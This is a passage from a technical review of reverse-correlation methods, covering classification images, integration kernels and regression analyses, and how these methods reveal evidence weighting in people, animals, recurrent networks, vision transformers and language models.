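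The newest designs match the noise to the pictures in the task, as in *Psychophysical Reverse Correlation Experiments are Accelerated via Novel Tailored Noise Generation* (Duwell and Greenberg, 2025). Duwell and Greenberg sampled these pictures through windows of different sizes and combined the samples into noise with a similar mixture of fine and coarse detail. They tested this noise on simulated observers, comparing each classification image with a correct one. Tailored noise gave readable images within 1,000 trials, instead of the usual 5,000 to 10,000. It did better than white noise and noise tailored to other tasks.

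A year later, Duwell and Greenberg (2026), in *Novel Tailored Noise Accelerates Reverse Correlation Experiments*, confirmed that tailored noise also requires fewer trials with people, who judged which way rectangles were tilted. Tailored noise produced a readable image in fewer than 1,000 trials, whereas white noise failed to produce one even with all 3,750. But there was no known template to compare the images with, so some of their structure may have come from the noise. The simulations had already shown that the mixture of detail in the noise affects which features stand out.

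*Reverse correlation of natural statistics for ecologically relevant characterization* (2025) warns that estimated templates can become uninterpretable without radially symmetric noise, in which all patterns of the same overall strength are equally likely. Structured noise lacks this symmetry but requires fewer trials.

### Vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of Borji and Lin's or Baker and colleagues' experiments using vision transformers or models that combine vision and language. The earlier findings may not apply to these models.

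The closest recent work gives white noise to vision transformers but does not compute classification images. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3, three families of models that learn from images without labels. They recorded the features each model computed for every patch of a noise image. Neighbouring patches of white noise are unrelated, yet some features formed smooth waves or grids across the image.

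To find out how much of this came from the models, Lin and colleagues averaged the features over four noise images, did the same for four others, and measured how much the two averages had in common. Anything shared across unrelated noise images must come from the model. The shared part was small in DINO and large in DINOv2 and DINOv3.

The same features also dominate the models' responses to photographs. In the medium-sized DINOv3 model, 2 percent of the directions in feature space accounted for 65 percent of the variance between patches. These directions interfere with a common method for finding objects, which groups patches with similar features. When Lin and colleagues scaled them down, the method correctly located an object in 68 percent of the photographs in one test set, up from 43 percent.

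They traced the effect to a training task in which the model predicts the features of hidden patches. In otherwise identical training runs, the pattern stayed strong through the last layers when the model trained on this task, but faded there when it did not.

A classification image shows how changes in the noise change the answer. It would not reveal this pattern, which is the same for every noise image and so cancels when the experimenter subtracts one average from another. The pattern's effect on a decision would look like a bias, so a classifier built on such features might favour the same few categories whatever the noise, as the older networks did. Lin and colleagues did not test this.

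## Kernels over time and what shapes them

When evidence arrives in sequence, as in a series of clicks, the experimenter can estimate an integration kernel, with one weight for each moment. The kernel is flat if every moment counts equally. Psychologists call it primacy when early evidence counts most and recency when late evidence does. Observers that work quite differently can have the same kernel, so its shape does not by itself show how the observer valued each piece of evidence.

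### Estimating the kernel

Keung, Hagen and Wilson (2020), in *A divisive model of evidence accumulation explains uneven weighting of evidence*, played people 20 evenly spaced clicks in one second, each in the left or right ear, and asked which ear had received more. Let $c_i$ be +1 if click i was on the left and −1 if it was on the right, and let p be the probability that the person answers "left". Logistic regression fits the equation

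$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1c_1 + \beta_2c_2 + \dots + \beta_{20}c_{20}$$

The constant $\beta_0$ is the person's bias, and the other 20 coefficients are the kernel. If $\beta_5$ is 0.4, moving the fifth click from right to left raises a 50 percent chance of answering "left" to 69 percent.

Each click had a 55 percent chance of being on the correct side, so the clicks within a trial were correlated. Regression corrects for this correlation, whereas comparing the average clicks before each answer, as for a classification image, would be misleading.

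A kernel needs more weights when the stimulus varies in other ways as well as over time. In *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, monkeys saw images whose content at 12 orientations varied over 16 frames, so a separate weight for each orientation in each frame would take 192 weights. The analysis used only 12 weights for orientation and 16 for time. This assumes that the profile over time is the same for every orientation. The time weights also had to be positive, so the analysis could not have revealed a frame whose evidence pushed monkeys against the choice it supported.

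Logistic regression fails for a deterministic network that computes a weighted sum of the evidence. The sum fully determines the network's choices, so scaling up the coefficients always improves the fit, and the estimates grow without limit. Ordinary linear regression of the logit difference on the evidence avoids this problem.

### Five clicks and three observers

Suppose each trial has five clicks, each equally likely to be on the left (L, worth +1) or the right (R, worth −1). A perfect adder sums all five and outputs "left" if the total is positive. A bounded adder does the same unless its total reaches +2 or −2, at which point it adds no more clicks and outputs "left" for +2 or "right" for −2. *Transient Oscillations of Neural Firing Rate Associated With Routing of Evidence* models monkeys' judgments of motion with this rule. A leaky adder includes every click but keeps only 80 percent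 of its previous total each time a new one arrives.

The table shows how each observer processes two sequences. The last column gives the kernel over all 32 possible sequences, calculated as the average click before "left" answers minus the average before "right" answers.

| Observer | Total for L L L R R | Total for L L R R R | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect adder | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1: left | 1, 2, 1, 0, −1: right | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
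| Bounded adder | 1, 2, stop: left | 1, 2, stop: left | 1.00, 1.00, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Leaky adder | 1, 1.80, 2.44, 0.95, −0.24: right | 1, 1.80, 0.44, −0.65, −1.52: right | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 1.00, 1.00 |

The bounded adder shows primacy, although every click it counts changes its total by 1. On half of the trials, the first two clicks agree and the total reaches the bound before the third. The kernel averages these trials, on which the third click has no effect, with those on which it still matters, and this lowers the third click's weight.

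The leaky adder's kernel is the mirror image, because the early clicks have faded by the time of the choice. Its effective weights rise smoothly from 0.41 for the first click to 1 for the last, but the kernel estimated from its choices on such short sequences has only two levels. Regressing its final total on the clicks would recover all five weights.

### Bounds and response delays

Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008), in *Bounded Integration in Parietal Cortex Underlies Decisions*, concluded that monkeys judging the direction of moving dots commit to a choice when the accumulated evidence reaches a bound, even if the dots are still moving, and that neurons in the parietal cortex reflect this. Primacy in a task where the experimenter sets the stimulus duration therefore need not mean that the monkeys saw the early motion better or gave it more weight.

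The bound itself is harmless if the experimenter knows when the observer stopped, as Okazawa, Sha and colleagues (2018) proved in *Psychophysical reverse correlation reflects both sensory and decision-making processes*. Suppose that the observer responds the moment its total reaches +B or −B, and that the experimenter calculates the weight for each moment t only from trials still running at t. If the evidence has no net direction and a standard deviation of τ, the kernel is

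$$K(t) = \frac{2\tau^2}{B}\,w(t)$$

where w(t) is the weight that the observer really gives to evidence at that moment. The proof uses a property of random walks: a total of x reaches the upper bound first with probability (B + x)/2B. Each unit of evidence therefore changes this probability by the same amount, whenever it arrives. For the bounded adder, B is 2, and a click that takes the total from 0 to 1 raises the chance of a "left" answer from 50 to 75 percent. The formula gives a kernel of 1, which matches the first two weights in the table. If the clicks continued until the observer stopped, and the experimenter left out the trials that had ended, every weight would be 1.

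The experimenter rarely knows when the observer stopped. Even people who may answer as soon as they are ready need time to perceive the evidence and to move. Evidence that arrives during this delay cannot affect the choice, so it lowers the kernel. The experimenter could easily cut a constant delay off the end of each trial, but real delays vary from trial to trial, often about as much as decision times do.

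Counting time backwards from the response also produces a misleading kernel, which climbs to a peak shortly before the response and then drops to zero. The drop comes from the delay. The climb appears even when the weights are constant, so it doesn't show that weight is growing. It arises because a decision ends only when some piece of evidence pushes the total over the bound. In the example, the click that makes the bounded adder stop always agrees with its answer.

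Other features of a decision can make the kernel rise. If the bounds move closer together over time, as they would for an observer under growing pressure to answer, later evidence has more effect. Okazawa and colleagues simulated observers with constant weights, combined such features in different proportions, and obtained falling, rising and flat kernels, so a flat kernel does not prove that an observer adds evidence perfectly either.

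Pooling trials of different lengths can also distort the kernel. For a perfect adder, each click has less influence on the choice when the trial contains more clicks. A click in a 20-click trial has about half the influence of one in a five-click trial. Late positions exist only in long trials, so the pooled kernel falls towards the end even though the observer weights every click within a trial equally.

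As a remedy, Okazawa and colleagues propose fitting an explicit model of the decision to choices and response times, then checking whether it predicts the kernel. They tried this with 13 people who judged moving dots and answered when ready. A model with a bound, a variable delay and constant weights fitted accuracy and response times almost perfectly. Without further fitting, it accounted for 57 percent of the variance in the kernels from trials with no net motion.

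In a second experiment, nine people judged which of two identities a face resembled while its eyes, nose and mouth changed independently about nine times a second. The eyes influenced the judgments most. The kernels for all three features fell over time, and a model with one constant weight per feature accounted for 74 percent of the kernels' variance.

Okazawa and colleagues then let the weights change during the trial. This did not significantly improve the fits, and the weights stayed constant for all but one of the 22 participants. In simulated data, the method could detect changing weights from a few thousand trials, so it would probably have found substantial changes in people. But it can only distinguish between causes that the model includes. It also requires response times, which a network that always answers after a fixed number of steps does not have.

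### Uneven weighting in people

People's kernels differ widely even in one simple task. Of the 133 listeners whose data Keung and colleagues analysed, 53 percent had a bump-shaped kernel, with most weight on the middle clicks. Another 31 percent showed primacy, 12 percent had a flat kernel and 4 percent showed recency. Keung and colleagues had excluded 55 people who were right less than 60 percent of the time, so the proportions describe the better performers. Uneven weighting accounted for about 27 percent of the 133 listeners' errors.

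A leak alone cannot produce a bump. It gives recency, while the reverse, a total that grows by itself between clicks, amplifies early evidence and gives primacy. Keung and colleagues explained the bump with divisive normalization, in which the total activity in a circuit reduces its response to new input. The weight of a click at time t in a sequence that ends at T is then proportional to

$$\frac{e^{-\lambda(T-t)}}{1+G(t)}$$

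where λ is the rate of the leak and G is the strength of the inhibition. The numerator is small for early clicks because they have had the longest time to fade. The denominator is large for late clicks because the inhibition builds up during the trial. Clicks in the middle suffer less from both. Changing the balance between the two processes also yields the other three profiles.

The model Brunton and colleagues developed for rats can also produce a bump, by combining its bound with adaptation to earlier clicks. With six parameters each, the two models fitted the listeners' choices about equally well, with average log likelihoods of −357.7 for divisive normalization and −358.5 for Brunton's model. A simpler model, with only a leak and competition between the two answers, did worse, at −364.2. The data rule out this simpler model but do not decide between the other two. Every trial had the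 same length and click spacing, so there was little variation in timing to help separate them.

Primacy has other possible causes. In the model of *The implications of perception as probabilistic inference for correlated neural variability* (2014), an emerging decision feeds back to the sensory stage and biases it toward matching evidence, which strengthens the decision. Observers may also pay less attention after strong early evidence. *Perceptual glimpses are locally accumulated and globally maintained at distinct processing levels* considered this explanation for primacy in people who combined two pulses of motion. A model without a bound, in which a strong first pulse lowered the weight of the second, reproduced the effect, but a quantitative comparison did not favour it over the bounded model.

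### Attractors and repeated stimuli

In the models so far, an observer that has reached a bound either stops for good or keeps adding. An attractor model allows it to settle on an answer and later change its mind. The decision variable x behaves like a ball in a landscape with two valleys, one for each answer. Prat-Ortega, Wimmer and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible categorization in perceptual decision making*, gave the landscape the height

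$$-\mu x - \alpha x^2 + x^4$$

where μ is the average evidence, which tilts the landscape towards the correct answer, and α sets the height of the ridge between the valleys. Fluctuations in the stimulus push the ball around. If they are weak, it stays in the first valley it enters, so only early evidence matters and the kernel shows primacy. If they are strong, the ball crosses the ridge repeatedly and its final position depends on late evidence, which gives recency. A longer stimulus has the same effect as a stronger one, because the ball has more chances to cross.

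Simpler models do not switch in this way. A bound that ends the decision gives primacy, or a flat kernel if the evidence is too weak to reach the bound. A bound that only stops the total from growing gives recency or a flat kernel, because later evidence can still bring the total back down.

Prat-Ortega and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 21 people compared the brightness of flickering stimuli. The average kernel changed from primacy to recency as the stimulus lengthened from 1 to 5 seconds. The attractor model reproduced this with the same settings for every duration, so the change does not require people to switch strategies. Other models can also produce various profiles, so Prat-Ortega and colleagues looked for predictions beyond the kernel.

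One prediction concerns accuracy. The tilt makes it easier for the ball to leave the wrong valley than the correct one. Suppose that it enters the correct valley first on 70 percent of trials. If moderate fluctuations later correct 40 percent of the wrong starts and spoil 5 percent of the correct ones, the final accuracy is

$$0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.40 = 0.785$$

As the fluctuations increase from zero, accuracy first falls because more trials start in the wrong valley. It then rises as corrections become common, and falls again when the ball crosses easily in both directions. In the simpler models, accuracy only falls. The effect is clearest when internal noise is weak, so a deterministic network is well suited to this test.

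Another prediction concerns how often answers agree in a double pass. Prat-Ortega and colleagues simulated repeated stimuli whose evidence added up to exactly zero, so that answers could not agree just because one side had more evidence. For one example stimulus, agreement was 53 percent when the fluctuations were negligible and internal noise decided the answer. It rose to 98 percent when the stimulus determined which valley the ball entered first and the ball stayed there. With stronger fluctuations, agreement dropped to 52 percent, because the ball crossed the ridge only if the internal noise pushed in the same direction as the stimulus. It reached 100 percent when the stimulus could push the ball across without help from the noise.

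None of the simpler models showed this dip. Prat-Ortega and colleagues presented it as a prediction and did not test it on people. An experimenter looking for the dip in a deterministic network would have to add noise to the network's internal state.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time, updating an internal state, a list of numbers, at each step. It can act as a perfect adder, a leaky adder or an attractor, depending on its connections. Training sets those connections, so the network's behavior depends on the data it was trained on.

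In *Neural Network Dynamics Underlying Flexible Adjustment of Temporal Evidence Weighting*, Vivar Aburto (2025) trained recurrent networks on sequences with different distributions of evidence over time. Networks that specialized in one kind of sequence developed uneven kernels, which Vivar Aburto interprets as the best adaptation to noise inside the network. Networks that learned several kinds one after another, as monkeys had, kept a kernel biased towards the first kind. When an extra input signalled which kind to expect, a single network could learn all of them together and adjust its kernel to each.

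Different computations can also produce similar behaviour. Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, trained networks to judge moving dots and to answer when ready. The networks answered faster and more accurately when the stimuli were easy, as animals do. But an observer that never adds up evidence over time could show this pattern too, by waiting for a single moment of motion strong enough to decide on. Such an observer would also show primacy. If one moment in five is strong enough, each moment has only 80 percent of the weight of the one before, because the observer is only 80 percent as likely to still be waiting.

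Wispinski and colleagues examined the networks' internal activity to find out which computation they used. About 73 percent of the units in the recurrent layer built up activity at a rate that depended on the strength of the motion, a sign of accumulation. Networks without recurrent connections instead appeared to base each decision on a single extreme moment.

*Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism* offers a behavioural test for cases where the internal state can't be observed. The experimenter inserts a burst of strong evidence but keeps the trial's average the same. The burst should not change the accuracy of an observer that adds up the evidence, but an observer that waits for extremes should do better if the burst favours the correct answer and worse if it favours the wrong one.

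With a deterministic network, the experimenter can test for a bound more directly by running a sequence twice with one element changed and tracking the difference between the two internal states. Suppose the third click changes from left to right. In a perfect adder, the totals then differ by 2 until the end. In the leaky adder, the difference starts at 2 and shrinks to 1.28 by the fifth click. In the bounded adder, the difference is 0 if the sequence began L L, because the adder has already stopped, and the full 2 if it began L R. An observer that really gave less weight to later clicks would show a smaller difference in both sequences. A network's state may contain hundreds of numbers and no obvious running total, in which case the experimenter has to train a decoder to predict the choice from the state at each step, as Wispinski and colleagues did.

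Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, showed how much the internal state can add to a kernel. Rats heard 1.3 seconds of randomly timed pulses that varied in side and pitch, and a cue indicated which of the two to judge. Pagan and colleagues also built recurrent networks for the task. In their analysis, a network holds its running total as a position along a line in the space of its internal states. A pulse pushes the state in a direction **i**, often partly away from the line, and the state settles back onto it. The pulse's lasting effect on the total is the product **s** · **i**, where **s** describes how the network's connections turn a push into movement along the line.

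A pulse must have a larger effect when its feature is relevant than when it is not. The difference between the two contexts splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta(\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{i}) = \bar{\mathbf{s}}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{i} + \Delta\mathbf{s}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{i}}$$

Here Δ is the difference between contexts and a bar marks the average over them. One network might receive a weaker input from irrelevant pulses, which changes **i**. Another might receive the same input but respond to it differently, which changes **s**. If both networks have a product of 1 in the relevant context and 0 in the other, they have the same totals.

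The timing of the effect is evidence about what changes between contexts. If the input changes along the line itself, a pulse has a different effect in the two contexts as soon as it arrives. The difference between a feature's kernel when it is relevant and its kernel when it is irrelevant is then flat over time. If the input changes only at right angles to the line, or if **s** changes, the difference appears gradually as the state settles. It has too little time to develop for pulses just before the choice, so the profile falls towards the end. This fall resembles primacy but can occur without a bound or a loss of attention.

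Thirty networks that Pagan and colleagues engineered to cover this range behaved as predicted. In seven rats, the slope of the profile also correlated negatively (−0.73) with the slope of the neural response to pulses. The correlation is negative because a response that grows after each pulse produces a profile that shrinks as the choice approaches.

However, the kernel cannot distinguish a change in the input at right angles to the line from a change in **s**, because both produce the same falling profile. In a network, the experimenter can tell which changed by calculating **s** and **i** in each context from the connections. In the rats, Pagan and colleagues could not observe **s** directly.

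They also trained 1,000 networks on the task from random starting points. Most of these solved it mainly by changing **s**, whereas neural responses varied widely between rats. The engineered networks had similar accuracy curves wherever they lay in the range, so the clustering reflects the solutions that the training method tends to produce rather than a requirement of the task.

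## Integration kernels of language models

To apply reverse correlation to a language model, experimenters decide in advance which parts of the prompt will vary, code each variant as a number, and regress the logit difference on these numbers. They cannot add Gaussian noise to text as they can to images, because words do not vary by small amounts. They also cannot average prompts as Borji and Lin averaged noise images, because the average of "cat" and "dog" is not a word. They could average the lists of numbers into which the model converts tokens, but the result might not correspond to any text.

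The variation can be a random sequence of symbols, each coded +1 if it favours one answer and −1 if it favours the other. It can also be the random presence or absence of words, sentences or facts, coded 1 and 0. *SelfCite* (2025) describes a method of this kind, ContextCite, which finds the sentences in a document that a model's response depends on. The experimenter records the response to the full document, then repeatedly removes random sentences, keeping each with probability one half, and calculates how probable the original response is each time.

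The regression predicts the logit of this probability, log(p/(1−p)), because logits suit a linear model better than probabilities do, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains. Suppose that two sentences each add 2 to a logit that starts at −1. The probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73 with one sentence and to 0.95 with both, so the second sentence raises the probability by about half as much as the first, even though both have the same effect on the logit.

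ContextCite fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that sets small weights to exactly zero. A response usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fit can succeed with fewer trials than there are sentences. Without the LASSO penalty and with enough trials, each weight would be the average logit on trials that include the sentence minus the average on trials that omit it.

That average can differ from the effect of removing the sentence from the full document. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the logit is 2 if at least one is present and −2 otherwise. Deleting either one from the full document leaves the logit at 2. But adding one raises the logit by 4 when the other is absent and by 0 when it is present, so each gets a weight of 2.

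### Counting letters

In the main condition of their letter-counting study, Xue and colleagues showed each model 40 letters, one per message, and asked which letter was more frequent. A sequence might contain 22 Es and 18 Hs in random order. After every letter except the last, they inserted the reply "WAIT" on the model's behalf, so that it always saw the whole sequence. After the last letter, they continued the same conversation in two ways, with the model either answering directly or first writing up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

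A running total that adds 1 for each E and subtracts 1 for each H solves the task and gives a flat kernel. Other conditions used 20 or 60 letters, changed the gap between the two counts, or made a fifth of the letters distractors, coded 0. Each of the seven conditions had 200 sequences. All seven models received the same sequences, both with and without reasoning.

The score for an answer combined the logits of its different spellings, such as "E" and "e". Let y be the difference between the two scores and $x_i$ the code of the letter at position i. Ridge regression finds the constant b and the weights w that minimise

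$$\sum_{\text{trials}}\Big(y - b - \sum_i w_i x_i\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i w_i^2$$

The second term discourages large weights, and Xue and colleagues set λ to 1. Three of the models returned scores for only their 20 most probable tokens, so some trials were unusable. In the main condition, this left 156 sequences for one of these models and 195 for another.

Direct answers were poor. Xue and colleagues measured quality by the negative log-likelihood, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. Lower is better, and an even guess scores 0.69. Direct answers averaged close to 0.69, and beat an even guess only in the two conditions with the largest gaps relative to the number of letters. A model can score this badly even if most of its answers are right. For example, a model that is right 70 percent of the time, but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.9,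 scores 0.76.

The kernel for direct answers has a small peak at the first letters, little weight through most of the sequence, and a steep rise at the end, so these answers make little use of most of the evidence. An observer that used only the last letter would be right on 55 percent of the sequences in the main condition. Direct answers also became less accurate as sequences got longer, even though the gap between the counts grew from 2 to 6.

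After reasoning, the models performed better at every length and gap, and the weights were nearly equal. The kernel was also higher overall, but its height depends on how far apart the scores are, so Xue and colleagues compared its shape instead. The two kernels come from the same sequences and conversations up to the last letter, so the change must come from what the models did after that. The number of reasoning tokens rose markedly with the number of letters in every model. It rose less when the gap was smaller and hardly changed with distractors. One would expect this if the models were counting the letters again.

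Because all the models saw the same 200 sequences, averaging over models does not remove chance effects of those particular sequences. The published error bars reflect only differences between models.

### How fixed letter counts affect the kernel

The letters in a sequence were not independent, because the experimenters shuffled fixed numbers of each. For T letters without distractors and a gap of g between the counts, the correlation between any two positions is

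$$c = \frac{g^2 - T}{T(T-1)}$$

In the main condition c is only −0.015, but there are 39 other positions, so the effect adds up. If the experimenter estimated each position separately, by averaging the product of its code and the score difference, the result would be approximately

$$1.015\,w_i - 0.615\,\bar{w}$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average weight. A flat kernel would shrink to 40 percent of its height, while the kernel of an observer that used only the last letter would hardly change. An uneven kernel would look more uneven than it is. With an average weight of 1.1, for example, weights of 1 and 2 would appear as 0.34 and 1.35.

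Xue and colleagues avoid this in their Appendix B.2 by defining each weight as the effect of one letter with all other letters held fixed, and by estimating all the weights together. This is possible because the more frequent letter changed from trial to trial. If E had always outnumbered the other letter by four, the total would have been the same on every trial, and no regression could have distinguished an equal increase in every weight from a change in the constant b. The ridge penalty lowers a flat kernel by only about 1 percent in the main condition and about 5 percent when the gap is 2.

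No two sequences in the main condition differ in just one letter, because changing one letter would change the gap. The experimenter therefore infers the effect of a single letter from the linear model, and could check it by changing one letter and running the sequence again.

The appendix also notes that the kernel cannot show whether direct answers depend more on later letters because earlier evidence leaks away or because later letters are given more weight as they arrive.

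### Comparing the kernel with attention

Language models use a mechanism called attention to carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns a weight to every position it can draw on, with the weights adding up to 1. In four of the seven models, Xue and colleagues recorded these weights at the position that produces the answer. They selected the heads that attended most to the letters using one half of the conversations, then measured those heads on the other half.

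Without reasoning, attention had a weak peak at the first letter and a strong one at the last, much like the kernel. With reasoning, the kernel became nearly flat, but attention to the original letters stayed concentrated at the two ends.

The kernel can differ from the answer position's attention weights because it measures a letter's total effect by every route, whereas this attention is only the last step of the calculation. Suppose the model writes "E: 22, H: 18" and the answer position attends only to these counts. Changing the fifth letter from H to E changes the counts and therefore the scores, so the fifth letter has weight in the kernel even though the answer position does not attend to it. Attention could also be concentrated on the last letter while the kernel is flat, if the model stored a running total there. Attention weights alone also do not show which answer the information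 from a position favours.

The reasoning texts that Xue and colleagues examined fit the first of these possibilities. In one trial with 20 letters, a model's attention moved through the letters in order as it counted, and again as it checked. The final position directed part of its attention to the written counts and conclusions. Xue and colleagues chose these trials as illustrations, so the trials do not show how often this happens, although most of the others they inspected looked similar.

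They conclude that reasoning probably creates a count that direct answers lack. Alternatively, the model may already have a count that reasoning helps it use. They did not test this possibility with a probe, a simple classifier that could detect a running total in the model's internal states during direct answers. They suggest two further experiments: supplying the correct counts in the prompt, with uninformative text of the same length as a control, and altering the counts the model writes.

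None of the models used more than 12 billion parameters per token, so larger models may count well without reasoning. The result may also depend on presenting one letter per message. Networks of this type can count in principle, and Xue and colleagues cite evidence that a commercial model keeps a running count of characters to predict line breaks.

### Ten games with feedback

To test whether practice teaches a model to weight the letters equally, Xue and colleagues had each model play ten games of 20 letters in one conversation, without reasoning. The model could wait for more letters or answer early, and after each game it was told only whether its answer was right. They ran 200 such conversations with distractors and 200 without.

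Over successive games, the models gave the correct answer less probability but became more confident, with their choices more concentrated on one option. The kernels showed recency throughout, and the last letter had more weight in games 8 to 10 than in games 1 to 3. Of the 20 positions tested, only the last changed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Attention to the current game's letters also shifted toward the newest one, although those letters received a smaller share of attention overall.

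The larger weight on the last letter may partly reflect the growing confidence. These kernels keep the original scale of the scores, so if the score differences doubled, every weight would double and the largest would change most. A significant change at only the last letter does not, then, prove that the relative weights became more uneven. One way to check is to divide each kernel by its average height.

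The cause of the decline is also uncertain, because experience, feedback and the length of the conversation increased together. A control group that played ten games without feedback could separate some of these influences. The kernels exclude the roughly 12 percent of games in which the model answered before seeing all the letters.

### Forgetful and stubborn memories

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) summarised uneven weighting in a single number, which let them compare people and models on one scale. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90 percent of the time and green otherwise, while the other three show each colour half the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the biased button. Some buttons are unavailable in each round. Forty-six people played 100 games each, and every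 language model played at least 1,400 games in each condition.

The player chooses which evidence to collect, so the experimenter cannot assign it at random. Guiomar and colleagues fitted an explicit model of the player instead of a separate weight for each round. In this model, a red result multiplies the odds of the pressed button against any other button by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and a green result multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. On a logarithmic scale, red adds 0.59 and green subtracts 1.61. After t rounds, the evidence from round u has the weight

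$$w_{t,u} = \begin{cases} e^{-\beta(t-u)} & \beta > 0 \\ 1 & \beta = 0 \\ e^{\beta(u-1)} & \beta < 0 \end{cases}$$

A player with a positive β gives less weight to older evidence. At β = 0.2, evidence from five rounds ago has 37 percent of the weight of the newest evidence. When β is negative, later evidence has less and less effect, so at β = −0.2, evidence from the sixth round has 37 percent of the weight of evidence from the first.

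In one game that Guiomar and colleagues reproduce in full, the player pressed button C seven times and saw five reds, mostly early. It pressed A four times, mostly late, and saw three reds. B and D each gave one red and one green. The table shows the total evidence for each button with three different memories.

| Memory | A | B | C | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, β = 0 | 0.15 | −1.02 | −0.28 | −1.02 | A |
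| Stubborn, β = −0.2 | 0.19 | −1.03 | 1.03 | −0.76 | C |
| Forgetful, β = 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.25 | −0.65 | 0.00 | B |

The correct answer was A. The language model gpt-oss-20b answered C after brief reasoning that mentioned only that C had been red twice. With more reasoning, it listed all 15 rounds, compared the proportion of reds for each button, and answered A.

Across models, too, the best players had a β close to zero, while weak ones were often strongly forgetful or stubborn. More reasoning generally moved β towards zero, consistent with the nearly equal weights that Xue and colleagues found after reasoning. Without reasoning, the letter-counting models showed mainly recency, but the models in the button game could err in either direction. Size, architecture and type of training together explained only 22 percent of the variance in β across 19 open models.

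A separate parameter, κ, describes how sharply the final choice depends on the accumulated evidence. It distinguishes uneven memory from low confidence, which both affect the height of the letter-counting kernels. When a player answers almost at random, κ is near zero and many values of β fit about equally well, so the estimate of β is unreliable.

A single β also allows only weights that rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat. It cannot describe the kernel of direct answers in the letter-counting task, which has peaks at both ends.

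Guiomar and colleagues also separated the accuracy that players lost by pressing uninformative buttons from the accuracy they lost by misusing the results at the final choice. For the eight models tested with both less and more reasoning, more reasoning reduced the loss from misusing results by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from uninformative presses by only 3.0.

In one game played by gpt-oss-20b, the evidence first favoured C and later A. With more reasoning, the network's internal state moved from the region typical of C to the region typical of A. With less reasoning, it stayed near C, as predicted by the fitted model, whose memory resists change. This is a single example, and the match does not prove that the internal state caused the answer.

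### Cues that the experimenter assigns

Regression can also estimate the effect of a prompt's content rather than the position of that content. In *discrete choice experiments*, the experimenter describes options by randomly chosen attributes and estimates how much each attribute influences the choice. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) repeated such an experiment with GPT models in place of people. It generated 10,000 random immigration scenarios from nine attributes, including an applicant's education, language skill and country of origin.

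If the experimenter assigns the attributes independently and at random, each weight estimates the causal effect of changing one attribute on the model's answer, averaged over the other attributes and prompts in the experiment. The weight does not show how the model processes the attribute, and the effect may differ for other prompts.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared such weights with models' own explanations. A model chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each described by four attributes rated low, medium or high. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model also named the attribute that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni varied the order of the attributes and of the two options, and asked for three answers to each version.

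Logistic regression gives each attribute a weight β. The attribute's contribution to a choice is βd, where d is the difference between the two options on that attribute. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy and 1.0 for safety. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and drug B is two levels better on safety, the contributions are 1.5 and −2.0. Safety then affects the choice more than efficacy does, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

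Across four families of models, each with and without reasoning, the fitted weights predicted 80.4 percent of choices on new problems. The attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice matched the one named in the model's output only 61.0 percent of the time. Some of the mismatches were near ties between the top two contributions. The mismatch rate was 42 percent in the quarter of cases where those contributions were closest, compared with 11 percent where they were furthest apart.

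Freedman and Toni tested which account was better by removing one attribute from the prompt in 314 cases where the two disagreed. Removing the attribute that the regression had identified changed the choice in 59.2 percent of cases, compared with 36.0 percent for the attribute that the model had named. The regression was therefore the better guide in these cases, though the stated attribute often mattered too. The cases came from only three combinations of model and task.

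A control experiment replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging. The regression identified the irrelevant attribute as the main influence in less than 2 percent of cases, so the method is unlikely to find strong influences where there are none.

A cue can influence an answer directly or by changing how much other cues count. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, separated these effects in a choice between a standard and a premium product. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as routine. In simplified form, their regression was

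$$\Delta = \beta_0 + \beta_H H + \beta_R \log r + \beta_{HR}\,H\log r$$

Here Δ is the logit difference in favour of the premium product, H is 1 for a treat and 0 for a routine purchase, and r is the factor by which the experimenters raised the premium price. The coefficient $\beta_H$ measures how far the cue shifts the choice when the price is unchanged, and $\beta_{HR}$ measures how much the cue changes the weight of the price. A similar regression estimated the same effects for quality.

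All 12 models chose the premium product more often when the prompt suggested a treat, and on average the rate more than doubled. According to a theory of human choice, such a cue should also make price matter less and quality matter more. In the 10 models that provided logits, both changes occurred in 26 percent of the combinations of model and cue. In 12 percent, both changes were the opposite of what the theory predicts, and in the rest only one fitted the theory. In terms of the linear observer, the cues shifted the criterion much more consistently than they changed the template as predicted.

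### Cues that vary naturally

Experimenters can also measure features of existing text instead of assigning them, but the weights are then harder to interpret because natural features tend to occur together. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) had a model choose between names or numbers and regressed its choices on features such as length, starting with a vowel, and being presented first. The experimenter can decide which name comes first, but choosing a name fixes both its length and its first letter. According to the paper, the regression may shift weight between correlated features.

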